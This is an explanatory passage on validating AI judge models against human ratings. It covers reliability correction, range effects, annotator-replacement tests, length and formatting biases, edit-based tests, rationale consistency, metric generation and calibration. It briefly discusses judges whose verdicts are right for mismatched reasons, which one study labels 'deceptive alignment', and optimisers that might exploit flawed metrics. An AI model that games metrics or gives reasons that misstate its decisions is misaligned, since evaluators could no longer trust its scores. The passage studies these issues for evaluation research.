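Part of the gap between 0.60 and 1 is the raters' doing. The average of three ratings in the invented example has a reliability of 0.70, so 30% of its variation is personal error, which no score could predict. Write $T$ for the part of the ratings that all raters share and $\rho_3$ for the reliability. If the personal errors are unrelated to the score, then

$$\text{corr}(S, H) = \text{corr}(S, T)\,\sqrt{\rho_3}$$

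The correlation with $T$ cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.70}$, or about 0.84, except by chance in the sample. Dividing 0.60 by 0.84 gives about 0.72, the correlation the developers could expect if they averaged the ratings of very many similar raters.

The squared correlation is 0.36, so the score accounts for 36% of the variation in the average ratings. Another 30% is rater error, and the remaining 34% is variation that the raters agree on but the score does not capture. Hiring more raters would reduce the rater error but would not improve the judge model's scores.

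The number of raters also affects how good a judge looks. The same judge would correlate at about 0.47 with one person's ratings and 0.64 with the average of five people's ratings. Two studies that report different correlations may therefore have equally good judges.

The correction depends on assumptions that developers can only partly check. If the raters talk to one another, the estimated reliability will be too high and the correction too small. If the judge's prompt contains example ratings by one of the three raters, the judge may copy that rater's habits, which would make the corrected correlation too high. The reliability must also come from the same kind of items and raters as the correlation, and it is only an estimate. A reliability of 0.60 would give a corrected correlation of 0.77, and 0.80 would give 0.67, so developers should report the uncorrected value too. Because $T$ includes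 any bias that the raters share, even a perfect corrected correlation would not prove that the score measures purpose.

In Tiwari's study, Llama's scores had a correlation of 0.275 with the human ratings, and Qwen's had a correlation of 0.340. Rater noise does not explain why these correlations are weak. Nine people rated every answer, and the reliability of their average was 0.996, so the highest correlation a model could reach was almost 1. Llama scored the answers 23.0 points higher than people did on average, and Qwen scored them 9.5 points higher. The mean absolute error was 27.7 points for Llama and 18.6 for Qwen.

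People seldom agree so closely about open-ended text. Perhaps the answers, which came from a tiny version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, were easy to tell apart, or perhaps the raters were not fully independent. Both judges are small, old models, so the result is weak evidence about the best current ones. It is still a useful warning to anyone who runs a small model locally to save money, particularly because Llama gave the same score all three times to 97.3% of the answers.

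### Agreement between two judges

The two judge models' scores correlated 0.531 with each other, more than either model's did with the human ratings (0.275 and 0.340). If human judgement were all that the two had in common, their correlation would be about 0.275 × 0.340, or 0.09. Most of their agreement must therefore come from something that the human ratings do not reflect. A developer without human ratings might have taken the agreement as a sign that both models were measuring quality.

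The study does not identify the cause. The two models were probably trained on much of the same text, and both used the same rubric, so they may have given higher scores to the same surface features. Using models from different companies does not solve the problem, since these two came from Meta and Alibaba.

Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. If one judge scores an explanation 80 and another scores it 30, at least one score is far from the human rating, so developers can prioritize that explanation when they collect more human ratings.

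### The range of the items

Correlation also depends on how much the items vary. Suppose the developers in the invented example drew equal numbers of explanations from each fifth of the score range, and that scores in everyday use have only half the standard deviation of those in the sample. The score accounts for 36 of every 100 units of variance in the sample's ratings. Halving the spread of the scores cuts the 36 to 9 and leaves the other 64 unchanged, so the correlation falls from 0.6 to $\sqrt{9/73}$, or about 0.35, even though the judge's typical error is the same.

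Conversely, if the developers added enough very good and very bad explanations to make the spread of scores 1.5 times as large, the correlation would rise to about 0.75. Both calculations assume a straight-line relation with equally large errors all along it.

Developers should report the standard deviations of the scores and ratings along with the correlation. If they recorded what share of everyday explanations falls in each fifth of the range, they can also weight the sample by those shares to estimate the correlation for everyday use.

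### Systems and single outputs

A score can rank systems almost perfectly while ranking their individual outputs poorly. In an invented example, a judge scores explanations from eight versions of an assistant. Within each version, the quality of the explanations has a standard deviation of 10 points and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 20, so the correlation between score and quality is $10/\sqrt{10^2 + 20^2}$, or about 0.45. If the developers average the scores of 200 explanations per version, the standard deviation of the random error shrinks to 1.4 points. When the versions' true averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation across versions is then about 0.99, as long as the judge is not biased toward any version.

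Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report agreement of the first kind in *PersistBench*. They tested whether chat assistants misuse stored facts about a user by bringing them into unrelated conversations or using them to flatter the user's beliefs. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. To check the results, six people assessed eight of the 18 models, and the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to turn these people's choices between pairs into a strength for each model. These strengths correlated −0.896 with the failure rates for unrelated facts and −0.884 with those for flattery. The negative correlations indicate agreement, since models that people preferred failed less often.

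These correlations are strong, but each is based on eight points. By the same interval formula as before, the first could be anywhere from about −0.52 to −0.98. The models also differed greatly, with failure rates for unrelated facts ranging from 4% to 91% across the full set of 18. Ranking such different systems is much easier than choosing between two versions of one assistant. The correlations also don't measure how often the judge was right to call a particular response a failure.

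Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, had people and two judge models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, assess 242 customer-service conversations on ten measures, such as efficiency and safety. They averaged each measure over the conversations and correlated each model's ten averages with the human averages, so each point in the correlation is a measure rather than a system. The correlations were 0.912 for GPT-4.1 and 0.943 for GPT-5 on retail conversations, and 0.295 and 0.592 on telecom conversations.

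A high correlation here means that the measures with high average ratings from people also had high averages from the judge, which does not show that the judge could tell a good conversation from a bad one. The retail result also depends heavily on one measure, the number of turns the system needed to recover from an error. Its average human rating was 2.5, while the other nine averages lie between 0 and 1. Without it, the correlations across the published averages fall to about 0.70 and 0.76.

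For the safety of irreversible actions in telecom, the human ratings averaged 0.99, while both judges averaged about 0.2. This disagreement matters more than any of the correlations. Singh and colleagues suggest that the judges were inconsistent when the safe choice was to hand the customer to a human. They also compared their three human annotators using averages, which they warn gives only an upper bound on how well people agree about individual conversations.

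### Letting a judge replace a rater

A correlation does not say how good is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a decision rule that compares the judge with individual people. It needs at least three raters and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 items. The steps are as follows:

1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each item, measure how far the judge's rating lies from those of the remaining raters, using the root of the mean squared difference. Do the same for the rater who was set aside.
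3. Calculate $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as that rater, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every rater and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

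For example, the steady judge gives the invented explanation with ratings of 3, 4 and 5 a score of 60 out of 100, which is 4.6 on the raters' scale. Compared with the rater who gave a 3, the judge wins because its distance from the other two ratings is 0.51 and the rater's is 1.58. The judge also wins against the rater who gave a 5 (1.21 to 1.58), but loses to the rater who gave a 4 (1.17 to 1.00).

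Calderon and colleagues suggest an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 when the judge would replace experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. Any value is debatable, and the choice can decide the result. In their experiments, nearly every model passed at values above 0.3 and nearly every model failed at values below 0.05. At 0.1, a judge that does equally well against each of three raters, with no ties, has to be closer on about 55% of 100 items or 51% of 300, so the test accepts a judge that is roughly as good as one person.

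In the invented example, the score's corrected correlation with the shared judgement is 0.72, compared with 0.66 for a single rater and 0.84 for the three-person average. Leaving bias aside, the score carries about as much information as 1.4 raters, which may be less than the developers need. It could replace one rater, but replacing all three would lose accuracy.

The judge won two of its three comparisons on that explanation although its score was ten points above the average rating. An individual rater's error is often larger than that, so a judge with a moderate constant bias can pass. The bias does little harm if the judge's rating is one of several, but it matters if the developers compare the score with a fixed cut-off.

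Skewed ratings can also give a model a high $\rho^f$ even when its scores correlate poorly with people's. On the summaries in SummEval, the small model Mistral-7B had a correlation of only 0.12 with people, yet it had the highest average $\rho^f$ of the six models tested. Calderon and colleagues traced this largely to one quality, factual consistency, for which people gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral gave it nearly as often, while the other models gave it about 30% of the time. Both numbers are accurate, since Mistral matched the usual rating but was little help in finding the bad summaries. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each quality separately and giving rare ratings more weight.

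The result also depends on the human raters. A judge can outperform careless raters more easily, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to publish the agreement between raters and to use a smaller $\varepsilon$ when agreement is low. A judge is also more likely to pass if it shares a bias with the raters.

The original test needs the same people to rate all the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human ratings for each and replaces one of them with the judge's. It then compares agreement in the mixed panel with agreement among the people, using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. By default, the judge may increase disagreement (1 minus alpha) by at most a tenth. If the people's alpha in the invented example were 0.44, the same as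 the reliability of a single rater, disagreement would be 0.56, and the mixed panel's alpha could fall to about 0.38.

In simulations with known right answers, the new test had the same rate of false acceptances as the old one but accepted more of the judges that were better than the simulated people. One real dataset, of small images, also had known answers. There, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

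Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when human agreement is below 0.2. Below about 0.1, even a judge that answered at random began to pass, because there was almost no agreement for it to reduce.

### Differences between tasks

An automated judge that agrees closely with human ratings on one task may agree poorly on another. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared the judgements of 11 language models with those of people on 20 datasets, together called JUDGE-BENCH. GPT-4o did best on average, but its results varied widely. Its Spearman correlation with people was 0.82 for the quality of reasoning about school mathematics, 0.35 for news summaries and 0.17 for one set of translations from Chinese. On yes-or-no and other categorical questions, its kappa ranged from −0.24 for the safety of conversations to 0.84 for how well a text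 followed instructions.

For some datasets, Bavaresco and colleagues give an "upper bound", the average agreement between a single rater and the combined ratings. GPT-4o exceeded it on recipes, scoring 0.78 against a bound of 0.65. An automated judge can exceed the bound because a single rater's errors lower it.

On graded scales, all the models agreed better with lay raters than with experts. The researchers guess that one reason is that lay people and language models both rely on surface features. The models also agreed better with people about human-written text than about machine-written text. For the invented assistant, using lay raters should therefore raise agreement, but the fact that its explanations are machine-written should lower it.

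Even with newer models, results still differ between tasks. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets. With the default prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, and with the best prompt for each combination, 95 did. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews. None passed on a dataset about loneliness, where human raters agreed very closely, with an alpha of 0.90. Replacing one human rating with Gemini 3.1 Pro's lowered alpha to 0.57.

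Results can also differ within a single dataset. In Tiwari's study, Llama's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.592 on factual questions and 0.026 on mathematics, though each group had only 60 answers. In the invented example, an overall correlation of 0.60 could combine a high correlation for explanations of moved files with a low one for explanations of deleted emails. The developers should calculate the correlation separately for each type of action, and if the assistant later starts to book meetings, they will need new ratings for those explanations.

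## Testing whether the score responds to the right features

A score can match people's judgements partly by rewarding length, as with the explanations of driving. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared pairs of outputs that researchers had designed to differ in quality. The better output was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, but people chose it in only 66.9%. A score based only on length would therefore have favoured the better output far more often than people did.

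*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes predictors that use only the surface form of two answers. On five public datasets, these predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot answers. Such clues are hard to remove from a dataset. In RewardBench, another benchmark, the better answer had to be no longer than the worse one, so choosing the shorter answer was right for 59.7% of the pairs.

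Many judge models favour longer texts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared news summaries and chose the longer one in about 74% of the decided pairs, although winning and losing summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. Other judges show no such preference, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that developers can miss these differences if they choose a judge only by its agreement with people.

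Suppose that, in the invented example, the number of words correlates 0.70 with the score and 0.50 with the human ratings. If the score and the ratings had nothing in common except length, they would still correlate at 0.70 × 0.50, or 0.35. The correlation that remains after allowing for length is

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.70 \times 0.50}{\sqrt{(1-0.70^2)(1-0.50^2)}} \approx 0.40$$

This adjustment may be too harsh. Stating a purpose takes words, so some of the link between length and ratings reflects the quality that the developers want to measure. They need more than one correlation to find out how much.

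### Convergent and discriminant evidence

A score has convergent evidence when it correlates highly with other measures of the same quality, and discriminant evidence when its correlation with measures of different qualities is low. Psychologists often put both in one table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used such a table to check a new questionnaire for language models against an established personality test. For example, the questionnaire's boldness scale was supposed to correlate with openness, and correlations between unrelated traits were supposed to be low.

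The developers in the invented example could ask the same three people to rate how fluent each explanation is. Suppose the purpose score then correlates 0.60 with the purpose ratings and 0.66 with the fluency ratings. The correlation with fluency may be higher because the score is measuring good writing, or because people agree more about fluency. If the average fluency rating has a reliability of 0.85, against 0.70 for purpose, both correlations come to 0.72 after correction for rater error. Equal correlations would still be poor discriminant evidence, unless people's ratings of purpose and fluency are themselves correlated.

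A score's name is a poor guide to what it measures. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five language models write one-sentence interpretations of what speakers meant in interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the sentences for coherence, faithfulness and correctness, among other things. Trained people rated 60 of them for accuracy, nuance and coherence.

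The researchers then compared the five models' averages. The judge's coherence score correlated more strongly with human ratings of accuracy (Spearman correlation of 0.63) than with human ratings of coherence (0.36). Its faithfulness and correctness scores each correlated at 0.90 with human ratings of coherence and 0.21 with human ratings of accuracy.

With only five models, neither coherence correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. The judge gave its top coherence score to 59 of the 60 sentences, and four of the five models averaged between 4.994 and 5 on a five-point scale. The ranking therefore depends mostly on differences of a few thousandths of a point. The coherence score probably measured very little, so the results are weak evidence that it tracks accuracy.

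Han and colleagues found that the judge often penalised a model for inferring something the speaker had not explicitly stated, even when people thought the inference was right. In one case, a speaker said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the speaker was astonished. People rated this interpretation 4.89 out of 5 on average, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not explicitly stated any astonishment.

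A judge can also be much more lenient than people about one quality. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, asked 12 people with a software background to pass or fail 24 AI-written explanations of program failures on four qualities. Three judge models did the same. The last column of the table gives the agreement expected if each judge kept its pass rate but passed explanations at random.

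| Quality | People's pass rate | Judges' pass rate | Agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 92% | 86% | 85% |
| Explains the causes clearly | 78% | 93% | 74% | 74% |
| Gives usable next steps | 90% | 96% | 88% | 87% |
| Is brief | 58% | 90% | 58% | 57% |

The judges passed about 90% of the explanations for brevity, while people passed 58%. Brevity is partly a matter of taste, and the 12 people were not unanimous about any of the 24 explanations. But random disagreement between them would not make the judges so much more lenient on average.

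The chance column does not support Porbeck and colleagues' conclusion that the judges are a reliable substitute for people on the other three qualities. One judge, Grok-4.1-fast, passed every explanation for usable next steps, so its 90% agreement is just the share of explanations that people passed. One model wrote all 24 explanations with all the available evidence, and few were bad enough to show whether the judges could recognise a bad one.

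In a separate, more encouraging result, DeepSeek-V3.2 worked with combinations of three kinds of evidence, and its repairs succeeded 89% of the time in the quarter of attempts with the highest-scoring explanations, compared with 34% in the lowest quarter and 50% without an explanation. However, the same model wrote and scored the explanations and made the repairs, so part of the difference may be because some bugs were easier for it than others. The qualities that best predicted successful repairs were identifying the problem, explaining its causes and giving usable next steps. Porbeck and colleagues therefore advise reporting each quality separately instead of combining them into one number.

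### Changing one feature at a time

In ordinary explanations, length, fluency and purpose tend to go together. Developers can separate them by editing a text in one respect and scoring both versions. Chen and colleagues describe the result with two rates. Let $J(x)$ be the judge's verdict on text $x$, and let $T(x)$ be the edited text. Then

$$S = \Pr\left[J(x) = J(T(x))\right] \text{ for edits that preserve the quality}$$

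$$R = \Pr\left[J(x) \neq J(T(x))\right] \text{ for edits that change it}$$

A judge that gives every text the same verdict has an $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has the reverse. Developers therefore need both rates, but most earlier tests of judge models measured only $S$.

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. The judges rarely reacted to changes in formatting or word order (average $S$ = 0.945), but missed about two thirds of the edits that made a claim overreach (average $R$ = 0.319). Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time.

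The developers in the invented example could test their judge model as follows:

1. Choose about 50 explanations from across the score range, leaving out any that they used to write the judge's prompt.
2. Edit each explanation in one respect. If a language model writes the edits, it should not be the judge model.
3. Ask people to rate both versions without telling them which is the original. Discard pairs in which the edit did not do what it was meant to do.
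4. Have the judge score each version separately, and average several runs if its scores vary.
5. Subtract the original's score from the edited version's score, then compare the average change with the change in human ratings.

Suppose the invented assistant moved a contract to make it easier to find, and explained, "I moved the contract so that you would find it next to the invoice." The developers make four kinds of edit:

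- **Change the length and keep the purpose.** "I moved the contract, which was in the Documents folder, so that you would find it next to the invoice." The score should stay the same.
- **Add purpose words without a purpose.** This edit starts from an explanation that gives no purpose, such as "I moved the contract to the March folder." The new version is "I moved the contract in order to put it in the March folder." It only restates the action, so the score should stay low.
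- **Replace the true purpose with a plausible false one.** "I moved the contract so that your colleague could open it." A score for how well an explanation states a purpose should stay the same. A score meant to catch false explanations should fall sharply, which is possible only if the judge model can see a record of what the assistant did.
- **Remove the purpose and keep the style.** "I moved the contract out of the folder that you opened earlier today." The score should fall a long way.

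The invented results below are average changes on the 0-to-100 scale across 50 pairs for each edit. People rated only how well each explanation stated a purpose.

| Edit | Expected change in score | Change in human rating | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, same purpose | None | +1 | +9 |
| Purpose words, no purpose | None | +2 | +14 |
| Plausible false purpose | None | −1 | −1 |
| No purpose, same style | Large fall | −40 | −12 |

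If the changes in score have a standard deviation of 15 points, each average has a standard error of $15/\sqrt{50}$, or about 2 points, so chance does not explain the rises of 9 and 14. Removing the purpose lowered the score by only 12 points, which is less than a third of the fall in the human ratings and a smaller change than empty purpose words produced. The judge model can still reach a correlation of 0.60 because the assistant's ordinary explanations usually contain purpose words when they contain a purpose.

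The score does not respond to false purposes, which is correct for the question the developers asked. They could rewrite the judge's prompt to fix the other problems, but they should then test the new prompt on new pairs, since they may have fitted it to the old ones.

Asking people to check the edits is worthwhile. Chen and colleagues used a model to lengthen sentences without changing their claims, but it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In the first batch of 46 such edits, most annotators saw a changed claim in 67.4% of the pairs. Rewriting the instructions three times did not solve the problem, but a filter for such phrases cut the figure to 10.9%. Even then, the annotators disagreed about whether extra detail changes a claim, and the researchers dropped the length edits. *JudgmentBench* has a similar difficulty, because rewriting an output to reach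 a target word count may also change its quality.

Testing a judge with both padded and shortened answers shows more clearly than either test alone whether it rewards completeness or length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) paired 50 answers with versions padded with filler, and another 25 with versions cut to about 40% of their length. A judge that rewards completeness should score the full answer above the cut one but should not score the padded answer above the original, while a judge that rewards length will score the longer answer higher both times.

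All five judges chose the full answer over the cut one at least 88% of the time, so that test alone could not separate the two kinds of judge. Comparing padded answers with the originals did separate them. Llama 3.3-70B preferred the padded answer more often than the original, by 44 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the original more often, by 12 points.

Formatting had a larger effect on most of the judges. On 30 pairs with the same content, two people preferred the version with markdown formatting 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. These models are no longer current, but the differences between them give developers a good reason to test their own judge rather than assume the direction of its bias.

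A judge may also lack people's bias towards purpose-based explanations. In the bachelor's thesis *Mechanistic vs. Teleological Explanations in LLMs*, Kędra found that two Gemini models strongly preferred mechanistic explanations of made-up biological traits.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Many judge models write out their reasons, so developers can also compare them with people's. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this agreement as rationale consistency, the average share of the human reasons that a judge also gives.

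Their main dataset, HelpSteer3-Atomic, has 1,000 comparisons of two AI responses, divided equally among code, general conversation, science and technology, and multilingual tasks. Experts had already chosen the better response and explained why. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific points and removed vague praise and repetition. The researchers kept comparisons with three to seven points and found no distortion in the 93 they checked by hand. They also built CW-Atomic, a set of 207 creative-writing comparisons, from 350 that people had annotated.

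The judge lists five reasons and then gives its verdict. Another language model compares these reasons with the human ones and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human reason, which stops a judge from earning full marks with one broad remark. If $M_k$ is the best possible total of match scores for comparison $k$, and $n_k$ is the number of human reasons, then

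$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{M_k}{n_k}$$

In one comparison, a user had asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose response B, as the human experts had. The experts gave four reasons:

- Response A left out the game's name.
- Response A used hashtags.
- Response A broke the character limit.
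- Response B left out the idea of playing in advance.

o3 gave three of these reasons, a rationale consistency of 75%. o3-mini gave none of them. It praised B for its emoji and for a heading that promised advertisements of under 100 characters, and did not check whether A kept to the limit. A test of verdicts alone would give both models full marks. If B had carried the same heading above advertisements that were too long, o3-mini might well have chosen it anyway.

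Across the whole dataset, o3 and o3-mini chose the experts' preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on this measure. The measure seems fairly stable, since two matching models gave nearly identical results and the ranking of judges was similar on the creative-writing set (a Spearman correlation of 0.85).

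A low value does not prove that a judge reasoned badly. Two human experts would not give identical reasons either, and a judge may identify a real fault that the experts missed. A judge may also have reached its verdict in a way that its written reasons don't describe. Wang and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but their results show only that the reasons don't match, not that the judge intended to deceive.

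The reasons still carry useful information. When the researchers trained a judge only to match human verdicts, its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of reasons in which it praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they rewarded both the verdict and the reasons, rationale consistency rose to 0.37. On JudgeBench, a separate test of difficult judgements, the larger of their two judges scored 82.0% with this reward and 75.7% with the reward for verdicts alone.

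The developers in the invented example could ask raters to write a line explaining each rating. If people mark an explanation down because it gives no purpose, and the judge model marks it down because it is short, the scores match only by coincidence. Edited pairs are the stronger test because they show which changes affect the score, regardless of the reasons the judge model gives.

### Building a metric from about 80 ratings

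Developers may not know which features people care about, particularly if they have only thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, present a tool that proposes possible metrics and uses human feedback to choose among them. It works in four steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model studies the task and the feedback and writes new metrics. By default, it produces ten judges with a single question each, five with detailed rubrics, one that learns from rated examples and one with an optimised prompt.
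2. **Retrieve.** The tool adds these to a bank of 48 existing metrics, then picks the 30 that seem most relevant to the task from their written descriptions.
3. **Regress.** It gives each metric a weight according to how well the metric predicts the human ratings, keeps the five with the largest weights and fits the weights again. It then drops any generated metric with a negative weight.
4. **Report.** It lists the chosen metrics with their weights and correlations so that people can inspect them.

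The regression uses partial least squares, which still works when there are many overlapping metrics and few ratings. Let $X$ hold the standardised metric scores and $y$ the human ratings. The method finds the weights $w$, with squares that add up to 1, that maximise

$$\operatorname{cov}(Xw, y)^2$$

It then rescales the weighted sum $Xw$ to predict the ratings. In this one-component version, each weight is proportional to the metric's own correlation with the ratings. For example, two metrics with correlations of 0.4 and 0.3 get weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The method therefore gives a large weight to any metric that correlates strongly with good ratings, even if people are responding to something else.

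In tests on three datasets, using 5 to 640 ratings, performance levelled off at about 80 ratings. With fewer than 80, the tool uses only the newly generated metrics, because some of the many existing metrics would match a small sample by chance.

Ryan and colleagues tested criterion validity by calculating Kendall's tau between the metrics and human feedback. With the language model Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics had the highest average correlation on all five tasks. Most leads were small, such as 0.342 against 0.334 for an ordinary judge model on chatbot answers. The largest was on product descriptions, where they report a gain of 33.4%, although their published averages, 0.382 and 0.272, differ by about 40%. The product-description dataset has only 100 items, and the 95% intervals for the two averages overlap. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics did worse than the ordinary judge on travel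 plans.

Ryan and colleagues tested construct validity, or whether a metric captures the intended quality, by comparing scores before and after texts were edited. Sensitivity is the share of deliberately worsened outputs that score lower than the originals. Stability is 1 minus the average change in score after edits that should preserve quality, such as replacing words with synonyms. Sensitivity ranged from 81.0% to 97.8% on three datasets, against a baseline of 50%, and stability was also above its baseline.

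These results are good but less conclusive than they look. A language model made the worsened versions, and a low score for one does not show which feature caused it. If the worsened versions also tended to be shorter, a metric that only counted words would have high sensitivity too. Human checks like those of Chen and colleagues would make the test stronger.

Ryan and colleagues also used the metrics to improve an airline-assistance agent on τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. They ran the agent eight times on each of 25 training tasks and used the benchmark's verdicts on these 200 attempts in place of human ratings. AutoMetrics produced three metrics from this data. The optimiser GEPA then improved the agent's instructions, guided in one run by the benchmark's verdicts and in another by the three metrics.

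On 25 other tasks, the original agent succeeded 60% of the time. After 2,000 attempts by the optimiser, success was 68% when it used the benchmark's true verdicts and 72% when it used the metrics. That difference is one task in 25, well within the margins of error, so the metrics worked about as well as the verdicts but not demonstrably better. The optimisation was also modest, and heavier training may exploit flaws in the metrics that this optimiser did not.

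The 200 attempts covered only 25 tasks, so they were less varied than their number suggests. Ryan and colleagues warn that generating a lot of synthetic data from few sources can produce metrics that reflect quirks of the dataset instead of quality. The tool chose five metrics, then dropped two because their weights were negative. This filter doesn't remove a metric based on a quirk that happens to correlate with success, because its weight is positive. The researchers therefore want people who know the field to inspect the chosen metrics.

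The same could happen with the 300 explanations in the invented example. If most of the highly rated ones describe moved files, the tool may select a metric that gives a higher score to any explanation that mentions a folder.

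## Calibrating the score and correcting averages

AutoMetrics used human ratings to combine several metrics into one predicted rating. The developers in the invented example have only one score, but they can likewise use their 300 rated explanations to learn which rating usually goes with a score of 60 or 90. This makes a single explanation's score easier to interpret. An average over thousands of explanations needs more care, because averaging does not cancel errors that go in the same direction.

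### Turning a score into an expected rating

Suppose that the invented scores average 60 and the human ratings, converted to the same 0-to-100 scale, average 50. Both have a standard deviation of 20. The straight line that best predicts the ratings is

$$\hat H = \bar H + r\,\frac{\sigma_H}{\sigma_S}\,(S - \bar S) = 50 + 0.6\,(S - 60) = 14 + 0.6\,S$$

A score of 60 becomes a predicted rating of 50, a score of 90 becomes 68, and a score of 20 becomes 26. The line removes the average bias of 10 points. It also pulls extreme scores towards the middle, because a very high score is usually partly due to the judge model's error.

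Calibration lowers the root mean squared error from 20.5 points to 16, while subtracting 10 from every score would have lowered it only to 17.9. The correlation is still 0.60. An error of 16 points is about one point on the raters' 7-point scale, and some of it comes from error in the raters' own ratings. Measured against the average of very many raters, the error would be about 12 points.

Isotonic calibration assumes only that a higher score never predicts a lower rating, not that the relationship is a straight line. The developers sort the explanations by score. Wherever a rating is lower than the one before it, they replace both with their average, repeating this until the ratings never fall. Six invented explanations, chosen so that the best line is again 14 + 0.6*S*, show the difference.

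| Score | Human rating | Linear prediction | Isotonic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| 35 | 40 | 35 | 35 |
| 55 | 30 | 47 | 35 |
| 65 | 60 | 53 | 60 |
| 85 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| 95 | 65 | 71 | 70 |

The root mean squared error is 9.1 points for the line and 4.1 for the isotonic predictions. Isotonic calibration is more flexible, so it can fit these six ratings more closely, including their errors, and its lower error here doesn't show that it is better. Its prediction jumps from 35 to 60 between scores of 55 and 65, and one more rating could move that jump.

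The developers therefore need to compare the methods on ratings they did not use to fit either one. They can split the 300 explanations into five parts, fit each method on four, predict the ratings in the fifth, and repeat until they have predicted every part. Explanations from one user's session should stay in the same part. The developers should also tune the judge's prompt on data separate from the human-labelled sample, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises.

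Calibrated scores vary less than the ratings they predict. In the invented example, their standard deviation is 12, compared with 20 for the ratings. If both have a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of the ratings but only about 5% of the calibrated scores are below 30. Counting low calibrated scores would therefore badly underestimate the number of poor explanations.

### Adding length as a second predictor

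Developers can also give the regression a covariate, a further feature of the text such as its length. In the invented example, length has a correlation of 0.70 with the score and 0.50 with the ratings. With every variable in units of its standard deviation, the weights are

$$w_{\text{score}} = \frac{0.60 - 0.50 \times 0.70}{1 - 0.70^2} \approx 0.49 \qquad w_{\text{length}} = \frac{0.50 - 0.60 \times 0.70}{1 - 0.70^2} \approx 0.16$$

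Adding length to the regression barely improves the predictions, raising the squared correlation from 0.36 to 0.37. The weight on length is positive, even though the editing test showed that this judge model gives padded explanations higher scores. This is because, among the assistant's ordinary explanations, longer ones get slightly higher human ratings than their scores predict.

It then applies the pattern to padded explanations too. Padding raised the invented score by 9 points and the human rating by 1. If the padding adds six words and the standard deviation of length is ten words, the predicted rating rises by 5.4 points without the length term and 6.3 with it.

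If length had a correlation of only 0.20 with the ratings, its weight would be −0.43 and the squared correlation would rise to 0.45. A covariate is useful when a feature affects human ratings and the judge's scores differently in ordinary outputs, but it doesn't stop anyone from deliberately exploiting the judge's weakness.

### Differences between texts, raters and groups

Researchers who calibrate scores with a single line assume that a score of 60 means the same thing for every text and reader. Others have relaxed this assumption in several ways.

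Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model the features of the text. Their method, Bridge, assumes that each response has a hidden human score $Z^h$ and that the judge's own hidden score is

$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma^\top X$$

where $X$ holds features such as length and $\gamma$ measures how far each one shifts the judge away from people. Bridge first reads off the judge's probability for every possible rating, or estimates it from repeated runs, and converts these probabilities into $Z^l$. It then fits a regression that predicts the human ratings from $Z^l$ and the features. The regression treats ratings as ordered categories, so it doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

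Maia Polo and colleagues fitted Bridge with 20 to 320 human labels and averaged the results over six judges. On both benchmarks, it beat the raw judges in accuracy and in how well their probabilities matched people's choices. It also did at least as well as ordinary logistic regression on those probabilities, and clearly better on one benchmark. These tests used no text features, and most of the improvement came from calibration alone. Putting up to 80 rated examples in the judge's prompt instead helped only slightly, but the researchers tried this with only one judge.

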